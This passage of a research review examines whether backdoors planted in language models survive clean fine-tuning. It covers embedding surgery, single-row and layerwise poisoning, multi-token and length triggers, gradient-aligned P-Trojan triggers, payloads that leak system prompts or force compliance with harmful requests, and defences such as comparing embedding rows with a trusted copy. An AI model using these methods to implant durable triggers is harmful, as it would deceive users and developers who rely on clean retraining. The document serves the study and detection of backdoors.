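The attack has two parts. In "embedding surgery", the attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate the target class, such as "great" and "excellent" for positive reviews, and replaces the trigger's row in the embedding matrix with the average of their embeddings. The attacker then trains the whole model on poisoned data, with a penalty whenever ∇P · ∇J is negative. The penalty favours weights at which training steps on clean data don't undo the poisoning. To estimate ∇J, the attacker needs the user's dataset or a similar one.

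After three epochs of clean fine-tuning on SST-2 at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the full attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, compared with 4% for an unpoisoned model. It reached 100% even when the attacker had only reviews from another source. But ordinary poisoned training also reached 100% in three of the four settings, so these conditions were too mild to show much difference between methods.

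A harsher test used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 instead of 32. The full attack's success rate (ASR) fell to between 50% and 63%, depending on the attacker's data, while that of ordinary poisoned training fell to between 10% and 40%. Leaving out embedding surgery lowered the full attack's ASR by 13 to 46 percentage points. Embedding surgery alone gave an ASR of only 30% to 39%.

Reducing only the batch size left ASR at 99.7%, but raising only the learning rate cut it to 65%. A higher learning rate can't change an embedding row whose gradient is zero. If the triggers were absent from the fine-tuning data, as Kurita and colleagues expected, the drop in ASR must have come almost entirely from changes to the other weights.

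They also tested weight decay and found no effect on ASR, but their coefficient was only 10⁻⁵. Over the roughly 6,000 steps of that run, AdamW-style decay would have shortened an untouched row by less than a millionth. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of much larger values, such as 0.1, which language model developers often use.

Triggers can be familiar words as well as obscure strings. The names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, also reached 100% under the milder fine-tuning. These names are common in business news but probably rare in film reviews. Whether a row survives depends on how often its token appears in the data that the user trains on.

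#### Changing a single row

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only the trigger's row of the embedding matrix. They inserted the trigger into many sentences and used gradient steps to find a row that made the model choose the target class. After each step they rescaled the row to its original length, which makes the change less conspicuous.

Because all the other weights stay the same, the model's output is identical to the original model's on any input without the trigger. In tests on classifiers that received no further training, ASR on SST-2 was 100% and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%. The attack worked even when the attacker had no film reviews and used sentences from Wikipedia instead. The researchers also gave one model five triggers, each tied to a different class, and all five worked nearly every time. Each trigger has its own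 embedding row, so adding one doesn't affect the others.

In a separate experiment, a user fine-tuned the altered model on clean data for three epochs. The ASR was then 100% on SST-2 and at least 98% on IMDb, a set of much longer film reviews. When the attacker had used SST-2 and the user trained on IMDb, the ASR was 98.3% with the single altered row, compared with 34.6% when the attacker had trained all the weights on poisoned data in the ordinary way.

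This is the best evidence that a backdoor can survive in one embedding, but Yang and colleagues don't report a test at the higher learning rates that had weakened the earlier attack. They also inserted one trigger per 100 words, so a typical IMDb review contained more than one. The tests before and after clean fine-tuning used different set-ups, so dividing one ASR by the other wouldn't give a true persistence ratio.

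#### Changing the layers that read the row

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tried to protect the rest of the backdoor. They reasoned that fine-tuning changes a model's upper layers more than its lower ones, and that ordinary poisoned training puts most of the backdoor in those upper layers because it computes the loss only from the final output. So they attached the same simple classifier to every layer and trained on the sum of the losses, which taught even the lowest layers to react to the trigger.

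Their clean fine-tuning was even harsher, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for film reviews. After it, backdoors from ordinary poisoned training had an attack success rate of only 12% on SST-2, compared with 9% for an unpoisoned model. The rate was 18% for Kurita and colleagues' method without embedding surgery and 56.5% for layerwise poisoning.

Li and colleagues then predicted the label from each layer of the fine-tuned model in turn. The trigger still had a strong effect in the lower layers, which faded only in the last few. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning changed the model but left the trigger's embedding row unchanged, because the trigger's signal still entered the network but the upper layers no longer fully turned it into the attacker's label.

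Layerwise poisoning had an ASR of only 15% when the attacker poisoned the model with SST-2 and the user trained it on IMDb. Inserting ten triggers per review instead of one raised the ASR to 56%, so a single trigger probably has too little influence in a long text. Layerwise poisoning also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues didn't include embedding surgery in their comparison, so they don't show whether protecting the lower layers works better than choosing a good embedding for the trigger.

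They also tried a trigger made of two rare tokens, training the model to ignore either one alone. On SST-2, the pair did about as well as a single token. On spam detection, it often did better, with an ASR of 72% versus 48% in one comparison. They suggest that learning the connection between two tokens has effects that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase.

The table gives the results on SST-2 when the attacker knew the user's dataset. The fine-tuning differed too much to rank the attacks.

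| Study | What the attacker changed | Clean fine-tuning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Trigger rows and all other weights | Rate 2×10⁻⁵, batches of 32 | Not reported | 100% |
| Kurita and colleagues | Trigger rows and all other weights | Rate 5×10⁻⁵, batches of 8 | Not reported | 63.1% |
| Kurita and colleagues | Trigger rows only | Rate 5×10⁻⁵, batches of 8 | Not reported | 38.6% |
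| Yang and colleagues | One trigger row | 3 epochs, rate not stated | 100% in a separate test | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | All layers, one-token trigger | Rate 10⁻⁴, batches of 32 | Not reported | 56.5% |
| Li and colleagues | All layers, two-token trigger | Rate 10⁻⁴, batches of 32 | Not reported | 54.5% |

### From classifiers to generative models

A BERT classifier makes one decision per text, so an altered embedding row only has to push that decision towards the attacker's class. A generative model has to produce the payload token by token. One vector might be enough to trigger something the model can already do, such as writing German, but it's less likely to store a long text the model has never seen.

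Some generative models use the same embedding table for input and output, so clean training can change a token's row even if the token never appears. Fine-tuning a BERT classifier doesn't update the trigger's row through the output, because the classifier doesn't score the whole vocabulary there.

An attacker who can only supply data has less control over where the backdoor is stored. Training on poisoned examples sends gradients to all the trainable weights, so the backdoor isn't necessarily confined to one row of the embedding matrix. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes backdoors planted during SFT whose trigger can be any single word, common or rare. A rare word still has an advantage in later training, because clean data are less likely to change its row.

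Evidence from generative models suggests that this advantage is limited. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) planted harmless backdoors in 11 models so that developers could recognise their own models, then fine-tuned these on ordinary user datasets to produce 51 models. Models learned the link between trigger and response less reliably, and lost it more easily, with methods based on short triggers than with methods that used longer inputs. Cui and colleagues found that the ASR of a trigger they had not optimised for persistence fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on SST-2. Neither result isolates the effect of the embedding, because the original poisoning could also change other weights.

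Rarely trained tokens come closest to the ideal case. A tokenizer's vocabulary can include tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data, so training on ordinary text is unlikely to change their embedding rows. *UTF* (2024) used such tokens to fingerprint four models of about 7 billion parameters. But each fingerprint paired a sequence of 11 to 15 tokens with a five-token answer, so the model also had to learn a connection across positions, which a single embedding row cannot store.

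In a more recent attack, *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first searches for a vector that makes a frozen generative model produce the attacker's output, then trains the model's weights to respond to that vector, and finally changes the embedding rows of several chosen tokens to match it. Different words, such as "truck" and "lorry", can then activate the same backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that the attack's ASR remains high after later fine-tuning. If the triggers are everyday words, token rarity can't fully explain this persistence, because their rows would receive gradients whenever the clean data contained them. The attack also changes other weights, so its survival doesn't show that the embedding alone preserves it.

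No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only one row of a generative model's embedding matrix, fine-tuned all the weights on clean data, and measured ASR before and after. Such a study could usefully copy the original poisoned row back into the fine-tuned model. If ASR recovered, fine-tuning had lowered it by changing the row. If ASR stayed low, the cause was changes in the layers that process the row.

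Developers sometimes change a model without further training by giving it another model's tokenizer and using software to estimate embeddings for the new tokens. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this by adding a single row to the donor model's vocabulary. The row has no noticeable effect in the donor, but the conversion turns it into one that makes the receiving model output a malicious token. Testing a row in one model therefore can't establish that it will be harmless in another. This isn't quite a backdoor in the usual sense, since the token appears in the output and needn't be in the input.

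### Comparing rows with a trusted copy

An altered row is easy to find if the defender has a trustworthy copy of the original model. Let Rᵢ be the trusted row for token i. The relative change is:

dᵢ = ‖Eᵢ − Rᵢ‖ / ‖Rᵢ‖

If someone has edited only one row, dᵢ is zero for every token but one. It's important to compare the whole vectors, not just their lengths, because Yang and colleagues kept the length of the altered row unchanged.

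The comparison can still work after legitimate fine-tuning, because an altered row that survives clean training also keeps the evidence of the change. Rows for common tokens will have moved, but in a model with separate input and output tables, the rows of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data should only have shrunk by the same small factor. In the earlier example, dᵢ would be about 0.01 for all of them, so a rare token whose row has changed direction would stand out. With a shared table, even the rows of absent tokens drift, so the defender would have to compare each rare token with other rare tokens.

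This check follows from how embeddings are trained, but none of the three BERT studies tested it. It would produce some false alarms, for instance when a developer has trained new tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. It could also miss a trigger made of common words, because their embedding rows normally change during fine-tuning.

Kurita and colleagues propose two other checks. One is to compare a file's cryptographic hash with the one its publisher lists, but this can't distinguish a malicious edit from legitimate fine-tuning and doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. The other is to insert each word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into a sample of texts and look for rare words that change the predicted label unusually often. The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and offensive language, but less so for spam, where the attack was weaker. Yang and colleagues recommend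 a similar scan.

A word-by-word scan needs no trusted copy, but it works only if the trigger is a single word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so there are about 900 million ordered pairs to test, which is why Li and colleagues used two tokens. Scanning is also harder in generative models, because the defender may not know what payload to look for. The trigger could produce almost any continuation, rather than forcing one class as it does in a classifier.

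Comparing rows avoids both difficulties, but it only works for backdoors that someone added after the trusted copy was made. If the model learned the backdoor from poisoned web text during pretraining, every official copy contains it, so there is no clean row to compare against.

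## Triggers made of several tokens or ordinary text

To respond to a trigger of several tokens, a model has to combine them in its later layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the text and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. If xₛ is the vector at position s, a head adds approximately this to the vector at position t:

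Σ aₜₛ W xₛ, over positions s up to and including t

W is a matrix of learned weights, and aₜₛ is the share of the head's attention that position t gives to position s. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately.

Attention heads can combine contributions from all the tokens of a trigger phrase into one vector at its last token, and an MLP can respond if the total is strong enough. A single word of the phrase supplies only part of that total, but this is sometimes enough for the MLP to respond. A similar word has a similar embedding, so it makes a similar contribution.

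Poisoned examples always contain the full trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model how much of it to require. The model learns this from examples that pair only part of the phrase with a normal answer, as in Li and colleagues' two-token attack on BERT.

Longer triggers also go off by accident less often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent leak data through its tools. One-word triggers misfired on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 94% in every configuration. But ordinary queries rarely contain text that closely resembles a trigger, so these results give little evidence of how the models would respond to half of one.

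### Partial, altered and separated triggers

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a trigger can change before it stops working. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5-3B and Gemma 2-2B on ten tasks with about 500 examples each. They inserted their main trigger, "James Bond", into 150 examples of sentiment and toxicity classification and changed the labels to the attacker's target label. When the input contained a phrase that wasn't a trigger, the models gave the target label about 20% of the time, so an attack success rate (ASR) of about 20% means the trigger has no effect.

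In the Llama model trained only on "James Bond", the full phrase had an ASR of 87%, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. Reversing the words lowered ASR substantially. Variants such as "Jim Bond" were weaker than the original but still had some effect.

A rough calculation shows how much the combination matters. Suppose that each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the attacker's label, log(p / (1 − p)). Starting from 20%, the separate effects of "James" and "Bond" would add up to an ASR of about 67%. The actual 87% suggests that the model also learned something about the two words together. (ASR is an average over many inputs, so this is only approximate.)

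In models trained on three unrelated phrases at once, each phrase's ASR stayed within 2 percentage points of its value when trained alone. Training on phrases with similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", made the backdoor much more tolerant of changes to the trigger. The table gives the ASR of "James Bond" with 20 other tokens between the two words.

| Model | Trained on "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With moderately similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
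|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 47.0% | 87.5% | 61.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50.1% | 97.2% | 65.3% | 56.2% |

Without similar triggers, inserting one token into the phrase lowered Llama's ASR from 87% to 74%, and inserting three lowered it to 45%, about the same as for "James" alone.

The results for moderately similar triggers are identical to two decimal places in Llama and Gemma, with both 3 and 20 inserted tokens, so some of these figures may contain copying errors. The multi-trigger models were also trained on more poisoned examples in total, because each trigger had its own set. That could explain some of their advantage over the single-trigger models, but probably not the large gap between very similar and less similar triggers.

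In the Llama model trained on very similar triggers, "James" alone had an ASR of 71% and "Bond" alone 52%. Adding their effects on the log-odds scale gives about 91%, slightly more than the 86% observed when the words were 20 tokens apart. Each word may simply have become a fairly strong trigger by itself. This explanation is simpler than that of Sivapiromrat and colleagues, who conclude that similar triggers teach the model to connect the two words over a long distance.

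Such a backdoor would be less precise, since any film review that mentioned someone called James could set it off. The 20% error rate doesn't rule this out, because it comes from models whose triggers share no words with the test phrase.

### Robustness and persistence

A backdoor is robust if it still works when the trigger changes but the weights stay the same, and persistent if it still works after the weights change. Sivapiromrat and colleagues say that similar triggers make backdoors more persistent, but they tested altered triggers without further training, which measures robustness.

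A backdoor that responds to many variants of its trigger might persist even if the model stops responding to one of them. But those variants would also appear more often in clean data, where training on normal answers could weaken the backdoor.

The same researchers came closer to testing persistence when they tried to repair the poisoned Llama model. They restored some of its weights to their values before poisoning, then retrained those weights for ten epochs on the same dataset without the poison. Resetting and retraining the embeddings alone lowered the average ASR only from 90.3% to 86.6%. Resetting and retraining all the MLPs lowered it to 26.8%, close to the 22.6% of a clean model.

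This backdoor therefore didn't depend mainly on altered embedding rows, unlike Yang and colleagues' single-token attack on BERT. Yet the embedding table differed more between the clean and poisoned Llama models than any other part did, so the size of a weight change doesn't reliably show where a backdoor is stored.

Clean retraining failed to repair the model effectively unless the original weights were restored, which suggests that the backdoor can survive a considerable amount of clean training. Sivapiromrat and colleagues give no ASR for the attempts without restoration, so a persistence ratio cannot be calculated.

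### How the Gaperon models respond to a trigger

The developers of Gaperon, a family of models trained largely on English and French, planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied these triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

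They used activation patching, which tests a component by replacing its output in one run of the model with its output from another:

1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger, and recorded each attention head's average output.
2. They ran it on passages followed by a fake Latin trigger with the same number of tokens.
3. They repeated the run with the fake trigger, replacing one head's output with the recorded average, and measured how much more likely the expected French or German word became.

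For head l and expected word y, the effect is:

Δₗ = log p(y | fake trigger, head l replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

A large Δₗ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. To find the heads that carry information about the language of ordinary text, the researchers repeated the comparison with French or German passages in place of the real trigger and English passages in place of the fake one.

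They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If X heads appear on both lists of ten:

J = X / (20 − X)

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads for a trigger with the ten for its language and found that three to six were the same, which gives an index between 0.18 and 0.43. Two random sets of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. They conclude that the backdoors take over components the model already uses for language.

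This is good evidence that triggered and ordinary French share some of the components that produce French words. It is weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. Both tests measure the effect on the same kind of output, so a head that helps produce French would appear on both lists however the model recognised the Latin phrase. Patching whole layers showed that the model recognises the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, but most of the heads with the largest effects are in much later layers.

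*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces in more detail how the 8-billion-parameter model processes the French trigger. The phrase has nine tokens, three in each word. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from these tokens into the vector at the last position. The effect is spread across many heads, and none accounts for more than about 3% of it.

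The order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders had a success rate of at least 96%, but the complete reversal dropped to 70%, so word order still has some influence. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. They suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the results, which gives much the same total in any order.

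After the early layers, the signal becomes hard to recognise as French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to distinguish French from English using the model's internal vectors. The probes correctly identified ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through many of the middle and later layers. Corrupting the vector at the last position in any of those layers still blocked the switch to French.

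The researchers interpret this as a signal orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French. However, they found that this direction is poorly defined in many of the layers concerned, so the failure of the probes is more reliable than the geometric interpretation. The MLP in the final layer accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect on the output, and it handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in much the same way.

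### What shared components might mean for removal

Neither Gaperon study trained the models further or tried to remove the backdoors permanently, so the implications for removal are inferences.

Deleting the shared heads looks unpromising because it could damage a model's German without stopping the French backdoor. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled these heads, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary text. In the two larger models, disabling the heads hardly affected French in either case, perhaps because extensive French training had given these models other ways to produce it. Corrupting the last position stops the French backdoor but can also make the output nonsensical.

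Sharing might also help a backdoor survive clean training. French text would keep the final stage working, because the model also uses that stage for ordinary French. The backdoor would fade mainly through changes to the early layers that recognise the Latin phrase, and clean text that never contains the phrase would affect those layers' recognition of it only indirectly. If so, a backdoor that uses a common skill should last longer than one whose payload the model rarely needs, such as gibberish. Testing this would require planting each payload in a separate model with the same trigger, then giving both models the same clean training.

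Removing one part of a trigger may not disable it either. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one trigger was a two-word phrase beginning with "Zenith". Removing the embedding direction for the token "Zen" left the trigger working and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, because that direction overlaps with the directions for common tokens.

### The edge of the token-level class

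Some backdoors have an ordinary token-level trigger but a payload that never appears in the poisoned data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, the poisoned examples are harmful requests that end with a particular word, each answered only with "Sure". After training on more than about 50 of these examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters began nearly every reply to a triggered harmful request with "Sure", and gave harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model did so less than 15% of the time.

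GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure" just as reliably, but then stopped without giving any harmful content. A model can therefore give the trained response without the harmful content, and a persistence test would have to measure both. *The 'Sure' Trap* claims that the attack persists under standard fine-tuning, but its experiments mixed the poisoned and clean examples in a single run, with no training afterwards, so it is unknown whether the attack would survive further training.

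A backdoor can also respond to a property of the input other than its particular tokens. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91%. Input length falls outside the token-level class because the same words can be harmless in a short input and part of the trigger in a long one.

Length can serve as a trigger because transformers need information about the positions of tokens. The backdoor responds to the relative distances between tokens, which the researchers showed by taking inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and changing only the position numbers that the model received. When they added a constant to every number, the model gave the attacker's label 24% of the time, about its normal rate. Doubling the numbers, which doubles the apparent distance between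 tokens, raised this to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

A backdoor triggered by input length can activate on inputs that are slightly too short, just as one triggered by a phrase can activate on similar phrases. In an experiment with a trigger length of 64 tokens, the backdoor activated on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, and the rate didn't reach 100% until 67 tokens. Wen and colleagues also tried to make a backdoor activate only when an input had both a minimum length and a rare token, but the model began to respond to the token in inputs that were too short. Adding more normal examples with lengths just below the threshold corrected this.

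They tested durability on a model they had trained on programming data to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input was long enough. After clean fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task, ASR fell to about 40%. If ASR was close to 100% before fine-tuning, as it was for long inputs in their earlier test, persistence was also about 40%.

A length trigger can't be as rare in clean data as an odd string. Any dataset with long inputs contains the trigger alongside normal answers, so the news articles may have partly counteracted the backdoor. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 100 such examples into the poisoned training data. ASR was still 95% for a backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length, but only 78% for one that required an exact length.

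Finally, a trigger made of particular tokens need not appear in the training data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues taught models a secret response to a secret prompt while keeping both out of the training corpus. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it.

The secret prompt was a sequence of 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten random tokens. The researchers searched for other texts whose gradients resembled the gradient of the secret pair. The data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues uses the same principle, but here the attacker creates new texts instead of choosing among clean ones. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens used to pretrain models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

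To check for the secret, Bouaziz and colleagues counted how many tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely predictions, for example its top 20. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance. The lowest was about 10⁻⁵⁵, but a p-value isn't comparable with an ASR. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, so three matches among 20 response tokens would give a p-value below one in ten million, even if the model never produced the secret response.

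The 2025 version of the study includes no training after the poisoned pretraining and leaves robustness to post-training for future work. In practice, the poisoned texts might not reach a model, because they read as a jumble of unrelated words and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality.

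## Why clean training erases some backdoors and spares others

Clean training changes weights that the model uses for both the backdoor and ordinary text. Each step may raise or lower the loss on triggered inputs, and most explanations of persistence start from an estimate of this side effect.

### The effect of one clean step

As before, P is the loss on triggered inputs and J is the loss on clean data. A clean step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇J. Expanding P around θ gives:

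P(θ − η∇J) = P(θ) − η (∇P · ∇J) + ½ η² (∇Jᵀ H ∇J) + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives of P, which describes how ∇P changes as the weights move. If η is small enough, the terms from η² onwards hardly matter. That leaves the approximation that Kurita and colleagues used to design their attack on BERT:

ΔP ≈ −η (∇P · ∇J) = −η ‖∇P‖ ‖∇J‖ cos φ

φ is the angle between the two gradients. ∇P points towards a weaker backdoor, and the clean step moves against ∇J. If the gradients point in similar directions, moving against one also means moving against the other, so P falls and the backdoor gets stronger. The table shows the change for gradients of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

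| Cosine between the gradients | Change in backdoor loss | Predicted effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.002 | Slightly weaker |
| 0.2 | −0.002 | Slightly stronger |
| 0.6 | −0.006 | Stronger, by three times as much |

Clean data can therefore affect a backdoor in three ways:

- **Absence of the trigger.** Some weights matter only when the trigger is present. Clean data give them almost no gradient, so they contribute almost nothing to the dot product.
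- **Active conflict.** The dot product is negative, and learning the clean task undoes the backdoor.
- **Incidental reinforcement.** The dot product is positive, and learning the clean task strengthens the backdoor.

A single backdoor can involve all three, in different weights. Both gradients also change over the thousands of steps in a training run. The rescaling in optimizers such as AdamW can change the sign of the result.

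### Absence and conflict

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), which proposes a way to remove backdoors from image networks, describes neurons that respond to the trigger but stay almost inactive on clean images. Their gradients on clean data are close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes them, just as it can leave a token's embedding row unchanged when that token is absent from the clean data.

Whether clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons depends on how the attacker trained the network. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and found backdoored networks in which clean images activated these neurons too. Clean training could then change the neurons, though not necessarily in a way that removes the backdoor.

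Gradients from clean training can also be small throughout the model. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) argues that when a backdoored model already performs its ordinary task well, it has little clean loss left to reduce, so further training on that task barely changes the weights.

Clean training may do little more to weaken a backdoor once its examples are no longer new to the model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model that fixes software by running commands. The first 3,000 clean steps cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20%, but another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered it only to 17%. They then continued from near that point with fresh examples, and ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. With the old examples, it was still 16% after 800 steps. The fresh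 examples recorded failed attempts at fixing software, whereas the old ones recorded successes, so novelty may not be the only cause.

Training can actively conflict with a backdoor even without triggered examples that contradict it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger is short, the request dominates the model's internal activations. Safety training pairs similar requests with refusals, so its gradients overwrite the path the backdoor uses. Cao and colleagues proposed using whole sentences as triggers so that the trigger would dominate instead. Their account could help explain why fingerprints with short triggers were easier to erase than those with longer inputs.

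Clean training is especially likely to conflict with a backdoor that activates without its trigger, because every clean example then corrects the backdoor directly. Zhan and colleagues accidentally produced one such model while testing variants of an attack. It gave the payload on 99% of clean prompts, and its ASR fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. The clean and backdoor gradients also conflicted in this model, and the researchers caution that the test doesn't separate the effect of that conflict from the effect of activating without the trigger.

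### Choosing a trigger for its gradient

Cui and colleagues tried to produce incidental reinforcement on purpose. Their attack, P-Trojan, assumes an attacker who publishes an altered model. The attacker chooses the trigger tokens τ that maximise:

cos φ(τ) = (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

G_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and G_c is the gradient of the clean loss. P-Trojan computes both with respect to the model's final-layer output vectors, because comparing gradients over all the weights would take a lot of computation and, in the researchers' view, be unreliable in so many dimensions. After choosing the trigger, the attacker trains the model on poisoned examples in the usual way.

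The attack was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-1B. The poisoned examples were SST-2 film reviews with the trigger at the end and a refusal to answer as the payload. They made up 40% of the training data, far more than someone publishing text on the web could expect to contribute. The models then went through two rounds of clean fine-tuning, first on SST-2 and then on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (MBPP).

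P-Trojan was compared with three other attacks. BadNet, named after the attack on image classifiers, used a fixed trigger of rare tokens, the same length as P-Trojan's. BadNet-CE chose the tokens that minimised the loss on poisoned examples, without using the clean gradient. BadEdit changed the model's weights directly, using 15 prompts and no poisoned training. The table gives ASR before and after the round on SST-2.

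| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

After the second round, P-Trojan's ASR was still 99% or 100% in every model, while BadNet-CE's was between 15% and 29%.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet's trigger worked on only 46% of inputs before any cleaning, so its fall to zero could mean that the model had never learned the backdoor well. BadNet-CE is a fairer comparison because it began at 100% in every model. Its fall to 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B is the best evidence in these results that the choice of trigger matters. But Cui and colleagues give a single figure for each condition and no measure of how much repeated runs would differ.

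The P-Trojan paper describes clean training on SST-2 as the worst case for the attacker because it uses the task that the backdoor targets. For P-Trojan it may be one of the easier cases, because the attacker chose the trigger to match the gradient of clean SST-2 data. The paper also tests a related dataset that grades reviews on a five-point scale, and a backdoor planted in mathematics problems instead of film reviews. The attack success rate remained 100% in both tests.

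BadEdit's results are harder to interpret. Its ASR hardly changed in the two larger models, although nobody had aligned its gradients. *BadEdit* (2024), which introduced the method, reports ASRs of up to 100% even after fine-tuning on the whole clean dataset, and Cui and colleagues say they followed its set-up. If the payload was one of the two sentiment labels, and the test included reviews for which that label was correct, a model with no backdoor would give it about half the time, so ASRs between 48% and 55% would be poor evidence that the backdoor had survived.

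A backdoor that resists clean training can still be easy to detect while the model is in use. Cui and colleagues tested the poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B with BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activations. It flagged 99% of triggered inputs, but also 10% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. The detector also leaves the backdoor in the model.

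### Replay and parameter freezing

People who fine-tune a model on a new task often want it to keep its old skills. To do this, they can mix examples of an earlier task into the new training data (data replay) or leave some of the weights unchanged (parameter freezing). Cui and colleagues compared data replay and a freezing method called FREEZE with ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-1.5B's second round of clean training.

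| Second clean round | P-Trojan ASR | Film-review accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

Without replay, training on the new tasks weakened both the model's skill with film reviews and the backdoor. Replay preserved more of each. Training on the replayed reviews repeatedly moves the weights in a direction that lowers the clean loss on reviews, and if the clean and backdoor gradients are aligned, the same updates lower the backdoor loss. Replay could also help by maintaining the layers that process reviews, since triggered and clean prompts are both film reviews in the same format.

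The main result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after both rounds, comes from the version with replay. LLaMA3.2-1B also received 2,000 clean reviews in its second round. Nearly 100% persistence is therefore not a general result for training on unrelated tasks, although the smallest model kept an ASR of 99%, apparently without replay.

Replay doesn't preserve every backdoor attached to the replayed task. In LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet-CE's attack success rate fell from 77% to 29% during the second round despite the replayed reviews. This supports the idea that P-Trojan's trigger has an advantage. But there are no results for BadNet-CE without replay, so replay might still have slowed its decline.

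FREEZE is weaker evidence for alignment because frozen weights keep their part of a backdoor whether or not it is aligned. FREEZE also cut programming accuracy to 10%, which suggests that the model could not change enough to learn the new task. An attacker can exploit the same principle even if the user freezes nothing. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Its attack identifies the modules that later fine-tuning barely changes, then trains only those modules to respond to the trigger, which can be an ordinary object such as a blue mug.

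### What the cosine leaves out

In the smallest model, Cui and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.60 for P-Trojan's trigger and 0.20 for BadNet's. They describe the lower figure as misalignment that conflicts with the backdoor, but it is positive, so by the first-order formula clean training should have strengthened BadNet's backdoor, only more slowly than P-Trojan's. Instead, BadNet's ASR fell from 100% to 70%.

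One possible reason is that the cosine compares gradients at the final layer, while the formula needs gradients over the weights. The chain rule connects the two, but some final-layer components affect the weight gradients more than others, and the connection differs between clean and triggered prompts. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 2 − 1 = 1. If the second component counted three times as much in the dot product over the weights, the result would be 2 − 3 = −1. So two gradients can have a positive cosine at the final layer and still conflict over the weights.

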